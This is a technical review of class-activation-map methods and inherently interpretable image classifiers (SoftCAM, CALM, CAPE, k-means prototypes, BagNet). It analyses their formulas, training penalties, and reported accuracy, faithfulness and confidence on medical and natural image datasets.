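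When Karjauv hid the object, ResNet-50 still predicted its class at one or more background positions in 28.7 per cent of the images, presumably from the surroundings. Karjauv also warns that the positions are not independent, because their receptive fields overlap. A local logit is therefore not the score the network would give that piece of the image alone.

The conversion has practical benefits. The network outputs the maps for all classes with the prediction, so nobody has to rely on separate software, which can fail to compute the method it names, as some Grad-CAM programs do. An auditor can also check that the displayed numbers average to the logit. But only the last step has become easier to inspect. The layers that produce the 2,048 channels are as opaque as before, so "self-explainable" is a generous description of the network.

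### In VGG-16, the new head is a different classifier

The first fully connected layer of VGG-16 takes the whole grid as input. In the standard version, the grid has 7 by 7 positions and 512 channels, so the layer has 25,088 inputs, each with its own weights. According to the appendix of *Soft-CAM*, the new head replaces every fully connected layer with a 1×1 convolution. The first layer then takes only the 512 channels at a single position as input and applies the same weights at every position. If it keeps its 4,096 outputs, it has about 2 million weights instead of about 103 million.

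Djoumessi and Berens write that the change preserves the model's complexity and capacity, which is true of ResNet-50 but not of this layer. In *TTE-CAM*, they acknowledge that VGG's weights cannot be copied into the new head because the sizes do not match.

The order of operations also affects the result. The old head combines positions before its non-linear steps, while the new one runs a small classifier at every position and then averages the outputs. Suppose two positions have the values 3 and −1, and a non-linear step sets negative values to zero. Averaging first gives 1, which the step leaves unchanged. Applying the step first gives 3 and 0, which average to 1.5. The new head also can't learn that a pattern counts only in the upper half of the image, or only when another pattern appears elsewhere, unless the convolutional layers have already encoded this.

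With SoftCAM, the values of VGG-16's map average exactly to the logit, even though the classifier at each position is non-linear. No map had this property for the original VGG-16, since neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM guarantees it for a head with several layers. The claim that SoftCAM makes a network more interpretable is therefore much stronger for VGG-16 than for ResNet-50, but the map explains a new network that has to be trained, not the original one.

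### A penalty on the map

For both networks, the real novelty is that training can act on the map directly. Djoumessi and Berens add two penalties to the usual classification loss:

Loss = CE + λ₁ Σ |A_c(p)| + λ₂ Σ A_c(p)²

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The sums run over all classes c and positions p, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The first penalty is called the lasso, the second ridge, and their combination the elastic net. The paper prints the ridge term without the square, but for a single number that would be the same as the lasso, so the researchers presumably meant the squared form. Earlier work used the lasso to make evidence maps sparser in BagNet, a network with small receptive fields.

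The lasso pulls every value towards zero with constant force, so it can remove small values entirely. The ridge penalty pulls less as a value shrinks, so it leaves many small values in place. For the same total evidence, ridge also favours maps that spread it over a wide area. For example, the maps 4, 0 / 0, 0 and 1, 1 / 1, 1 both give a logit of 1 and a lasso term of 4, but the ridge term is 16 for the first and 4 for the second.

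Here the lasso discourages evidence that cancels out, rather than favouring the compact map. The map 4, 0 / −1, −1 has a lasso term of 6, while 2, 0 / 0, 0 gives the same logit with a term of 2. The lasso also discourages responses to background that appears equally in images of every class, because these add to the penalty without helping the classification. This is probably why maps trained with the lasso look cleaner.

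A strong penalty can also make the network less confident. Raising one map value by a small amount changes the logit by only 1/N of that amount, so the cross-entropy pulls on each value with a force of

|predicted probability − correct probability| / N

For one four-class task, Djoumessi and Berens set λ₁ to 0.0009 for ResNet-50. With 256 positions, the two forces balance when the probability is off by about 0.23. If the network could adjust each map value separately, training would do little to raise the probability of the correct class above 0.77. But the positions share weights, so this is only a rough guide to the penalty's strength.

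The penalty also narrows the shift ambiguity, in which adding the same amount to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the earlier two-by-two example, class A had the map 4, 0 / −1, −1 and class B had 0, 0 / 2, 2. Changing the weights turned these into 4, 0 / 5, 5 and 0, 0 / 8, 8 without affecting any probability. The change raises the lasso term, summed over both maps, from 10 to 30 and the ridge term from 26 to 194, so training with either penalty would favour the first pair.

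Of all the pairs that give the same probabilities, exactly one has the smallest ridge penalty, the pair whose class values average zero at every position. Here that is 2, 0 / −1.5, −1.5 for A and −2, 0 / 1.5, 1.5 for B, the same result as subtracting each channel's average weight. With two classes, several pairs can have the same lasso penalty. In the bottom row, B leads A by 3 at each position. Values for A and B of −1 and 2, 0 and 3, or −3 and 0 all have a lasso term of 3, so the same lead can appear as evidence for B, evidence against A or a mixture. Most of the SoftCAM experiments used two classes and the lasso, so a difference map remains the safer display. Even when a penalty selects a single pair, the choice is a convention, because all the pairs give the same probabilities.

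### Accuracy on three kinds of medical image

Djoumessi and Berens tested SoftCAM on three public datasets. The first has 45,923 photographs of the retina, called fundus images, which the networks classified by whether they showed damage from diabetes. The second consists of optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. For the main task, distinguishing healthy eyes from eyes with drusen (small deposits under the retina), 34,962 scans were available. The third has 14,863 chest X-rays with or without signs of pneumonia. All the networks started from ImageNet weights and trained for 70 epochs, or passes through the data. The table gives the share of test images that each network classified correctly.

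| Network | Fundus | OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 0.899 | 0.994 | 0.953 |
| ResNet-50, SoftCAM without penalty | 0.899 | 0.994 | 0.942 |
| ResNet-50, SoftCAM with lasso | 0.895 | 0.996 | 0.941 |
| VGG-16, original | 0.907 | 0.994 | 0.952 |
| VGG-16, SoftCAM without penalty | 0.915 | 0.994 | 0.957 |
| VGG-16, SoftCAM with lasso | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.953 |

Without a penalty, the largest fall in accuracy is from 0.953 to 0.942 for ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, or about 25 of the roughly 2,200 test images. This fall must come from differences between training runs, such as the random starting values of the new head, rather than from making the model interpretable. The SoftCAM version without a penalty can compute exactly what the original model did, and the copied weights in *TTE-CAM* kept the full 0.953. Changes of about a percentage point elsewhere in the table,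 including the gains for VGG-16, may be equally accidental.

The lasso itself reduced performance only slightly on these tasks, partly because the researchers chose the strongest penalty that did not noticeably harm performance on the validation images. The drop was larger when the networks had to distinguish four conditions in OCT scans, where accuracy fell from 0.967 to 0.947 for VGG-16 and from 0.970 to 0.963 for ResNet-50. Accuracy hardly changed on five grades of diabetic eye damage.

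### Comparison with post-hoc maps

The researchers compared SoftCAM's maps with those of five post-hoc methods applied to the original networks. They had expert annotations of lesions for 65 fundus images and 40 OCT scans, and boxes around the affected areas in the X-rays. To score a map, they enlarged it, divided it into patches of 33 by 33 pixels and ranked the patches by their average value. Precision is the share of the 15 highest-ranked patches that touch an annotated area. To measure faithfulness, they ran a deletion test on the patches. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with precision first (higher is better) and the deletion score second (lower is better).

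| Method | Fundus | OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.22 / 0.77 | 0.12 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| LayerCAM | 0.25 / 0.76 | 0.11 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.97 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 / 0.75 | 0.15 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.38 / 0.69 | 0.36 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.82 | 0.56 / 0.98 |
| SoftCAM without penalty | 0.40 / 0.79 | 0.46 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.95 |
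| SoftCAM with lasso | 0.52 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.95 |

SoftCAM with the lasso had the highest precision on all three datasets, with a very large lead on OCT scans. With VGG-16, its lead on OCT was similar (0.82, against 0.36 for the best post-hoc method), but Grad-CAM matched it on fundus images at 0.65 and was slightly more precise on X-rays.

These comparisons mix the effect of the method with that of training, because SoftCAM's maps come from different trained networks than the post-hoc maps. On any one ResNet-50, SoftCAM without a penalty and Grad-CAM give the same map apart from scaling, a constant and clipping. In the OCT results for ResNet-50, however, SoftCAM's precision was 0.46 and Grad-CAM's was 0.15. This gap must come from the separate training runs or from how the software processed the maps, so it is not evidence in favour of the new layer. Processing alone can have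 some effect, since Djoumessi and Berens report in *TTE-CAM* that CAM scored 0.33 and Grad-CAM 0.39 on the same network for fundus images, with identical faithfulness scores.

The further rise to 0.86 with the lasso is more convincing evidence that the penalty helps, although it also comes from a separate training run. If the effect is real, the penalty not only made the map cleaner but also produced a network whose evidence lies closer to the drusen.

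Faithfulness is harder to compare across networks because the score depends on each network's confidence. Suppose hiding some patches halves the difference between two logits. If the difference falls from 8 to 4, the probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.982, a relative drop of less than 2 per cent. If it falls from 2 to 1, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73, a relative drop of 17 per cent. A penalty that lowers confidence could therefore improve the deletion score even if the map ranked the patches no better. Hiding random patches for each network would have provided a baseline.

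Guided Backpropagation had the best faithfulness score on fundus images for both networks, at 0.69 for ResNet-50 and 0.72 for VGG-16. It also narrowly beat SoftCAM with the lasso on OCT scans for VGG-16 (0.65 to 0.66). These results count against SoftCAM, but they also raise doubts about the faithfulness test, because Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues. It may score well because its maps highlight edges. Hiding patches full of blood vessels and lesion borders may lower a network's confidence whether or not the map reflects what that network learned.

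Djoumessi and Berens also note that the most faithful maps did not always match the experts' annotations best. On fundus images, SoftCAM with the lasso had the highest precision for ResNet-50 but one of the worst deletion scores. They suggest that networks may use signs of disease that people do not see. The pattern could also arise if the deletion test rewards edge detection or if the annotations miss some lesions.

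For X-rays, the researchers also measured how much of a map's positive evidence lay inside the boxes (activation precision) and how strongly the map covered the boxes (activation sensitivity). These measures suit pneumonia, which can affect a large part of a lung. With ResNet-50, the lasso had the highest activation precision, 0.654, but a sensitivity of only 0.182. Ridge had a precision of 0.440 and a sensitivity of 0.316, which fits its tendency to spread evidence out. Without a penalty, SoftCAM scored 0.526 and 0.251, almost the same as Grad-CAM's 0.525 and 0.252, as expected from the formulas. Score-CAM had the highest sensitivity, 0.318, so good coverage of the boxes did not require a penalty. With VGG-16, ridge had clearly higher sensitivity (0.396) than the post-hoc methods (at most 0.303).

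The experiments included no other inherently interpretable models, such as networks that compare image parts with stored examples, a comparison left for future work. The results therefore can't show whether a penalised class map is a better design than its direct competitors. Djoumessi and Berens also name the coarse 16 by 16 grid as a limitation, which matters for small lesions. The penalty can't make the grid finer because it only clears existing positions.

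### Reading class weights as prototypes

Swapping pooling and the linear head also lets us interpret an ordinary network as a prototype model. Such models compare an image's features with prototypes, stored vectors that stand for typical patterns, and predict from the similarities. In *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) prove that a standard network with average pooling and a linear head has this form. Each class's weights serve as its one prototype, the similarity at each position is the sum of the products of weights and features, and the network averages these similarities over all positions to make its prediction.

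The proof uses the same algebra as for CAM. Boubekki and Clemmensen themselves find the resulting prototypes unsatisfactory. A good prototype should resemble the data it represents, and they measured this resemblance with the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the average cosine between a class's weights and the pooled features of its images was only about 0.5. The weights only have to separate the classes, so they need not resemble the features of each class's images. The exact figure is also somewhat arbitrary, because adding the same vector to every class's weights would change the cosines without changing any probability.

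Their remedy is k-means, an algorithm that divides data into groups and returns the centre of each. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) introduced this conversion, which runs k-means on the pooled features of each class's training images, then assigns a new image to the class of the nearest centre. The convolutional layers stay as they are. In Boubekki and Clemmensen's experiments on photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy fell only from 79.1 to 78.6 per cent. ProtoPNet, a network that learns its prototypes during training, reached 66.4 per cent.

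With one centre per class, the new classifier is again a linear head. The squared distance between the pooled features z and a centre c is ‖z‖² − 2 z·c + ‖c‖². The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest centre is the one with the highest value of

2 z·c − ‖c‖²

This is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so it has a class map like any other linear head. With several centres per class, a difference map can still show exactly why one centre was closer than another. The advantage of using centres is that each can be illustrated with the training images nearest to it. However, *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* makes clear that the result is another model, not an explanation of the original. Similar accuracy does not mean that the original network made its decisions by comparing images with these centres.

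Boubekki and Clemmensen also moved the prototypes to the grid, before pooling. The model assigns each position to its nearest centre and predicts the class with the most positions. A user can check this count by eye, but a position with faint evidence has the same weight as one with strong evidence. Accuracy on the birds was 75.2 per cent. To get finer maps, they added features from two earlier blocks of the network, which have larger grids. Accuracy on the birds then fell to 52.8 per cent, 26 points below the original network, though the abstract describes the reduction in performance as slight.

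## Models that assign class probabilities to each location

The values of a CAM or SoftCAM add up to a logit, but users usually see a probability. The network averages the positions together, then applies softmax to turn logits into probabilities. A classifier can instead apply softmax at each position and then average the probabilities.

A classifier with two classes might produce logits of 4 and 0 at the first position of a two-position grid, and 0 and 2 at the second.

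| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 1 (average) |
| Average first, then softmax | – | – | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Softmax at each position | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.55, 0.45 (average) |
| Shares of the averaged probability | 0.49, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.44 | 0.55, 0.45 (sum) |

The probability of 0.55 for the first class is exactly the sum of 0.49 from position 1 and 0.06 from position 2, but the 0.73 can't be split this way. A difference map can divide its log-odds (the logarithm of 0.73/0.27, which is 1) among the positions, but equal increases in log-odds don't produce equal increases in probability. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while raising them from 4 to 5 adds about one, so how much a position changes the probability depends on all the other positions.

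The order of averaging and softmax can also change which class the model predicts. If two classes have logits of 6 and 0 at one position and 0 and 2 at each of two others, averaging the logits before the softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.66, while averaging the probabilities from each position gives it only 0.41. The results differ because a single position can have an arbitrarily large logit, but its probability cannot exceed 1.

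### CALM: a hidden variable for the location of the cue

Kim and colleagues built a classifier called CALM (class activation latent mapping) around the second order. It assumes that the cue for recognising an image x lies at one grid position z, which is hidden because no training label gives it. Two small branches on top of a ResNet-50 produce the probabilities. One computes P(y | x, z), the probability of class y if the cue is at z, with a softmax over the classes. The other computes P(z | x), the probability that the cue is at z, by making its outputs positive and dividing them by their sum. The model multiplies the two and adds up the products:

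P(y, z | x) = P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y, z | x)

The first line is the map for class y, and the second is the prediction. With equal position weights, the prediction for the first class in the example above is 0.55. If the second branch instead assigned weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the two locations would contribute 0.79 and 0.02, and the prediction would be 0.81.

Users can therefore understand the values in the map. A share of 0.49 means the model assigns a 49 per cent probability that the cue was at that location and the image belongs to this class. Kim and colleagues could at best describe a value in a CAM heatmap as a feature value from before pooling and softmax, measured relative to the largest such value in the image.

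The cue's location is only the model's estimate, because nothing in training checks where the cue was. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that images and labels alone may not reveal which cue a model should use. They also point out that CALM still enlarges its grid to the size of the image without accounting for receptive fields.

Because the values are probabilities, simple arithmetic on them gives other maps. Dividing the first class's shares by their total gives 0.89 and 0.11, the probabilities that the cue is at each location given that class. Summing the maps for all the dog breeds gives a map of the evidence for any dog. Subtracting the second class's map from the first's gives 0.48 and −0.38, which add up to 0.10, the first class's lead in total probability.

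Kim and colleagues trained the model in two ways. The marginal-likelihood loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the final prediction, with y as the correct class:

Loss = −log Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

Expectation-maximisation first uses the current model to estimate where the cue was, given the correct class, and then treats that estimate as if it were a label:

r(z) = P(y, z | x) / P(y | x)

Loss = −Σ_z r(z) log P(y, z | x)

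In the example, r is 0.89 and 0.11, so training mostly raises the probability of the class at the first position. r can be computed with an older copy of the model, but the researchers used the current one and held r fixed while computing the gradient. With this choice, both losses have the same gradient, −Σ_z ∂P(y, z | x) divided by P(y | x), so two runs that differ only in the loss should produce the same network, apart from rounding.

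### Completeness, sensitivity and the limits of a share

Kim and colleagues compare CAM and CALM on conditions, called axioms, that earlier work proposed for methods that attribute an output to parts of the input. The completeness axiom requires the values attributed to the parts to add up to the output. Kim and colleagues take the output to be the class probability, not the logit, so CAM fails this axiom. CALM meets it because it computes the class probability by adding up the values in its map.

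The sensitivity axiom requires a location to have a non-zero value exactly when changing the input there would alter the output. CAM heatmaps violate this axiom because rescaling clips negative values to zero, even though those locations lowered the logit. In CALM, a location's share of the class probability is above zero exactly when that location contributes to the prediction.

This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because a position's share is not its effect on the class probability. Removing position 2 would raise the first class's probability from 0.55 to 0.98, yet position 2 has a share of 0.06 in that class, which looks like faint support. CALM's shares cannot be negative, so evidence against a class appears only as a small value or in a difference map.

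CALM also removes the shift ambiguity of CAM, because the softmax at each position cancels any value added equally to all the class scores there. However, a position in a deep network can respond to most of the image, so in principle two CALM networks could give the same probabilities for every image but divide them differently among the positions. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that models with identical outputs will always receive identical maps is therefore too strong.

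### Bird parts, object boxes and accuracy

Kim and colleagues evaluated CALM with the same test of difference maps on similar bird species in which CAM had an average precision of 29.6 per cent. For each of 191 pairs of species, they compared lists of 312 attributes, such as a black crown, to find the body parts that differ, then used annotated points to locate those parts in each photograph. CALM scored 34.3 per cent when trained with expectation-maximisation and 27.3 per cent, below CAM, when trained with marginal likelihood.

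Mucsányi and colleagues caution that this does not measure faithfulness, and note that the two maps are on different scales. Suppose one species has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and each species' map has half of its total on the breast. The difference there is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, although the breast is equally important to both. Dividing each map by its total would make this difference zero, but the differences across the image would no longer add up to the difference between the two species' probabilities.

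In a second test, the researchers blurred the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far accuracy fell relative to blurring random pixels for the same classifier. This baseline makes comparisons between networks fairer. CALM did best on birds and on everyday objects from the OpenImages collection, where blurring 10 to 50 per cent of the pixels brought the relative accuracy of the expectation-maximisation version close to zero. Its advantage was smaller on ImageNet.

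CALM's maps are often too narrow for finding whole objects, because they mark the parts that distinguish a class. Kim and colleagues therefore also summed the maps of classes with the same body plan. The table gives scores averaged over three network designs. The scores are the rate of acceptable boxes for ImageNet and birds, and pixel-level precision for OpenImages.

| Map | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
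|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| CAM, related classes summed | 60.6 | 63.4 | 60.0 |
| CALM, expectation-maximisation | 62.5 | 52.5 | 62.7 |
| The same, related classes summed | 62.8 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| CALM, marginal likelihood | 62.6 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| The same, related classes summed | 62.7 | 68.0 | 62.3 |

Summing makes no difference on OpenImages because the researchers treated each of its 100 classes as having its own structure. For birds, the sum covers all 200 species, so the class probabilities at each position add up to one and only the position weights, P(z | x), remain. The best bird boxes therefore came from a map that contains no information about the species.

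Accuracy is where CALM has a price. The table shows the percentage of images that ResNet-50 classified correctly.

| Classifier | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 74.5 | 70.6 | 72.1 |
| CALM, expectation-maximisation | 70.4 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| CALM, marginal likelihood | 70.6 | 59.6 | 70.9 |

The 12-point gap between the two versions on birds is puzzling, since their losses as described have the same gradient. The gap must come from something else, perhaps the code or another training setting, so it is weak evidence about which loss is better. It also makes the small gain over the ordinary head on birds hard to trust. The drop of about four points on ImageNet is more convincing because both versions show it.

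### Why averaging probabilities can cost accuracy

Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to the simplicity of the last step, which leaves more work for the earlier layers. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) helps to show what that work is by deriving the conditions under which different rules for combining probabilities are correct. Averaging is correct if an unobserved variable determines which of several cases applies, as CALM assumes about the cue. If two reports are independent evidence about the same case, and both start from even odds, their odds should be multiplied.

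If two positions each give a class a probability of 0.8, averaging the probabilities gives 0.8, while multiplying the odds gives a probability of 0.94. Averaging suits alternative cases and multiplying suits separate pieces of evidence, which a bird's beak and wing seem more like. An ordinary head can multiply the odds because it adds up contributions to the log-odds. CALM averages, so its prediction can never exceed the highest probability at any single position. It can become more confident only if earlier layers combine information about the beak and the wing at one position. ResNet-50's large receptive fields allow this, but the value at that position then no longer shows where either part is.

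Training is also harder. With an ordinary head, every position receives the same push towards the correct class, (1 − P(y | x))/N. In CALM, the push on the correct class's logit at position z is

r(z) · (1 − P(y | x, z))

If one of two equally weighted positions gives the correct class 0.5 and the other gives it 0.001, the second has an r of 0.002 and learns very little. This suits the assumption of a single cue, but training can keep favoring whichever position happened to do well early on. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) describes the same effect in ensembles, which combine several networks to make one prediction. Training on the average of their softmax outputs gave worse results than training on the average of their scores, and it did less to improve the networks that did badly.

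*Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from brain recordings. The study combined several recordings of a person hearing the same speech sound or word, or imagining the same digit. Training on averaged logits gave the best results in six of seven settings. In the seventh, with imagined digits, averaging probabilities worked better. However, the probability-averaging method was trained on single recordings and averaged only at test time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging before or after softmax.

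### CAPE: the same idea without a second branch

*CAPE*, short for "CAM as a Probabilistic Ensemble", gets the position weights from the class logits themselves. Let A_c(z) be the logit for class c at position z, including the linear head's constant, and let Ā(z) be its average over all classes. The share of position z in the probability of class c is

[ exp A_c(z) / Σ_d exp A_d(z) ] · [ exp Ā(z) / Σ_q exp Ā(q) ]

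where d runs over the classes and q over the positions. The first factor is the class probability at z and the second is the weight of z. In the two-position example, the average logits are 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The first class has shares of 0.72 and 0.03, which add up to 0.75.

The paper also writes the formula as a single softmax of A_c(z) + Ā(z) over all positions and classes. The two forms are different classifiers, although the paper treats them as equal. The single softmax also gives more weight to positions where some class has a very high logit, so in the example it gives the first class 0.94 instead of 0.75. Both forms produce exact shares.

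CAPE uses Ā because a position with high logits overall probably contains part of an object. But an ordinary classifier's predictions do not depend on this average. For example, adding 3 to both logits at position 2 would leave the ordinary prediction at 0.73 but change the first formula's result from 0.75 to 0.22. CAPE's position weights are therefore close to arbitrary unless it is trained. On ImageNet, the untrained weights gave the same accuracy as equal weights, as expected if Ā hardly varied between positions.

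The researchers found it difficult to train the CAPE layer directly with cross-entropy, so they used distillation, in which one classifier learns to copy another's probabilities. They softened the ordinary head's output by halving its logits before the softmax, and trained the CAPE layer to match it. In the variant that needed less computation, they added the CAPE layer to a finished network and trained only that layer. In the other, they trained the whole network from scratch, but only the ordinary head's training signal updated the convolutional layers. On ImageNet, they trained the CAPE layer to match the ordinary head only on images where the two predicted different classes.

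| Last layer of ResNet-50, accuracy in per cent | ImageNet | Birds | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 76.1 | 83.3 | 90.5 |
| Equal weights, no training | 74.0 | 79.0 | 89.5 |
| CAPE weights, no training | 74.0 | 80.6 | 87.4 |
| CAPE, cross-entropy only | 73.0 | 80.5 | 88.8 |
| CAPE, added to a finished network | 74.4 | 82.1 | 90.3 |
| CAPE, trained from scratch | 74.6 | 82.2 | 89.8 |

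The remaining loss in accuracy is 1.5 points on ImageNet, which is smaller than CALM's, and 1.1 points on birds. With a Swin Transformer, a network in which positions exchange information, adding the CAPE layer to a finished network matched the ordinary head on birds (87.1 per cent), probably because the positions had become very similar. If all positions have the same logits, the order of softmax and averaging makes no difference, but the map no longer shows a location. Consistent with this, all the methods the researchers displayed for this network gave widespread maps.

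### A large fall in confidence

CAPE changed the models' confidence more than their accuracy. On ImageNet validation images, the ordinary head's average confidence in its predictions was 79.7 per cent, reasonably close to its accuracy. Average confidence fell to 46.7 per cent for CAPE added to a finished network and to 6.8 per cent for CAPE trained from scratch, although the latter was right about three times in four. On birds, it fell from 75.7 per cent to 23.5 and 17.7 per cent respectively.

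*CAPE* suggests that the cause is the large number of position-class pairs that share the total (49,000 for ImageNet). Background probably contributes too. Karjauv points out that standard classifiers have no background class, so even an empty patch of sky must be scored as one of the known objects. If a bird fills 10 of 49 equally weighted positions and the others spread their probability over 1,000 classes, the bird's total cannot rise much above 0.20. The prediction would still be correct, because that total would be the highest. The softened target may also explain some of the fall, since the ordinary head's average confidence was 49.3 per cent after softening.

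Low confidence weakens the main argument for these maps, because a share of a probability is easy to understand only if the probability is believable. If a model reports 6.8 per cent when it should have reported about 75 per cent, dividing the 6.8 per cent exactly among locations helps little.

### Comparing classes and adding up regions

CAPE is more useful for separating similar classes. On ImageNet, the maps for the two most likely classes overlapped by 11.0 per cent for CAPE added to an already trained network, compared with 84.4 per cent for CAM, counting positions above 20 per cent of each map's maximum. On birds, the figures were 13.4 and 75.9 per cent. When CAPE was trained from scratch, the overlap on ImageNet was 56.8 per cent. The lower overlap follows largely from CAPE's formula, which makes classes compete for probability at each position, so it is not independent evidence that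 the maps are faithful.

CAPE's shares can also be added up over regions and images, unlike the values in rescaled heatmaps. The blood-cell images came from 171 people, some with chronic myelomonocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer. Each image centred on one white blood cell. Three haematologists judged 153 of the images and matched the biopsy diagnosis only 48 to 60 per cent of the time, so nobody knew which parts of an image a classifier should use. The researchers outlined the nucleus and the rest of the cell with a segmentation network, then totalled the shares for each type of region. Positions outside the cell accounted for 55 per cent of the total probability in the model trained from scratch and 65 per cent in the other model.

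This finding warrants investigation. The researchers note that the area outside the cell is the largest, and suggest studying the red blood cells there. The classifier might also have learned something about how the slides were prepared. But ResNet-50's receptive fields allow a position outside the cell to respond to the cell itself, so the totals do not prove that the surroundings mattered.

### Why the inexact map scores better

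On common heatmap tests, the exact CAPE map often does worse than CAM. *CAPE* therefore adds a second map, μ-CAPE, where μ stands for the regions that classes share. This map shows the pre-softmax values A_c(z) + Ā(z), with negative values set to zero. The same model produces both maps. The table shows the average drop in confidence when the heatmap masks the image; lower is better.

| Map | ImageNet | Birds |
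|---|---|---|
| CAM | 12.6 | 21.2 |
| CAPE, added to a finished network | 17.5 | 22.2 |
| μ-CAPE, same model | 12.7 | 15.9 |
| CAPE, trained from scratch | 34.7 | 27.1 |
| μ-CAPE, same model | 10.7 | 10.3 |

The exponential in the softmax explains the difference. In the single-softmax form, the first class in the example has shares of 0.930 and 0.006, while μ-CAPE gives the same positions values of 6 and 1. Dividing by the maximum gives the second position a brightness of 0.007 in the exact map and 0.17 in μ-CAPE. The exact map therefore darkens much more of the image, including parts that support several breeds at once, such as a dog's body, and confidence falls.

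In that form, both maps rank the positions identically, apart from those that clipping sets to zero. The better score would then come from contrast alone, not new information about the model. The values of μ-CAPE also no longer add up to the prediction, which was the property that motivated the method. The exact map did better on a test that removes the highlighted region instead of keeping it. On ImageNet, confidence fell by 59.7 per cent for CAPE added to a finished network, compared with 49.2 per cent for CAM, although a less confident model tends to show larger relative falls.

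### What the exact split is worth

A CAPE map explains only the CAPE classifier. *CAPE* warns against using the map to explain the ordinary head from which that classifier was distilled, because the two predicted different classes for about 12 per cent of ImageNet images and 11 per cent of bird images. Even the untrained version, which has exactly the same weights as the ordinary head, differed from it on 12.6 per cent of ImageNet images. Anyone who keeps the ordinary head for its accuracy and shows the CAPE map beside it is giving a post-hoc explanation that describes a different model. The same applies to a CALM network trained to stand in for an existing classifier.

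Assigning probabilities to each location seems a poor trade if the aim is to explain why a model chose one class over another. A difference map from an ordinary head already splits the log-odds exactly, without reducing accuracy or confidence. Probabilities per location are more attractive when users need to total the evidence over regions, images or groups of classes, as in the blood-cell study. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that some applications can tolerate a four-point loss of accuracy for a clearer view of the model. That is reasonable, but the fall in confidence should be counted too, and it may matter more than the lost accuracy to a doctor deciding whether to order another test.

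Eshghi and colleagues list probabilistic maps among the field's current directions, but recent designs differ on whether to average across locations before or after converting scores to probabilities. *Look Closer* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images, applies a softmax to the scores for each crop and then averages the probabilities. Its maps show which crops the detector rated as likely to be AI-generated, but the real artefacts may be elsewhere. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a chest X-ray classifier, averages the logits of separate patches before computing a probability. For display, it can multiply each patch's logit by the probability for the whole image. If the average logit is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the rescaled values average 1.76, which is neither the average logit nor the probability.

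## Tying each value in the map to known pixels

Djoumessi and Berens placed a class-evidence layer, SoftCAM, on an otherwise unchanged network. Such a layer makes the last step of a classifier easy to check, but every earlier layer remains opaque. One value in the map can still depend on most of the image, and Zhang and Günther found deep grid positions that responded mainly to pixels outside the corresponding image tile. A bright spot over a lesion therefore shows that the grid position there raised the logit, but it does not show that the lesion did.

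To tie each map value to known pixels, BagNet and its medical successors start from small patches of the image. B-cos networks keep large receptive fields, but their layers multiply together into a single set of pixel weights for each image.

### BagNet: scoring small patches separately

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50 by replacing most of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters and changing some strides. A 1 by 1 filter with a stride of 1 takes nothing from neighbouring positions, so only the remaining 3 by 3 filters widen the receptive field. Five layers of these, the middle three with a stride of 2, give fields of 3, 7, 15, 31 and finally 33 pixels, working back from the last layer. The researchers built versions with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide.

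BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch, applies a linear classifier to get one score per class, and averages the scores over all patches to get the logits. This is the same arithmetic as in CAM, but each score in BagNet depends only on one small patch.

With 17-pixel patches, BagNet had the correct class among its five best guesses for 80.5 per cent of ImageNet images, about as often as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2 per cent of the image, it did so for 87.6 per cent, compared with 90.1 per cent for VGG-16. BagNet shrinks its grids less than ResNet-50 does and was much slower, processing about 155 images per second compared with ResNet-50's 570.

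Brendel and Bethge collected the highest-scoring patches for each class to see what BagNet had learned. For the tench, a large fish, many showed fingers against a greenish background, because people often hold the fish up for the camera. BagNet also mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of the edges of some green cucumber. Pixels outside a patch cannot affect its score in BagNet, whereas in an ordinary network the fish could have influenced a warm area over the fingers through the receptive field. The map still doesn't explain why fingers scored highly, because a deep network computes each patch's score.

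The restriction also lets a user predict the effect of some changes to the image. If two changes are more than a patch width apart, their joint effect on a logit is exactly the sum of their separate effects. The same patch gets the same score in any photograph. Because patches overlap, covering one spot changes the scores of several patches, all close to that spot.

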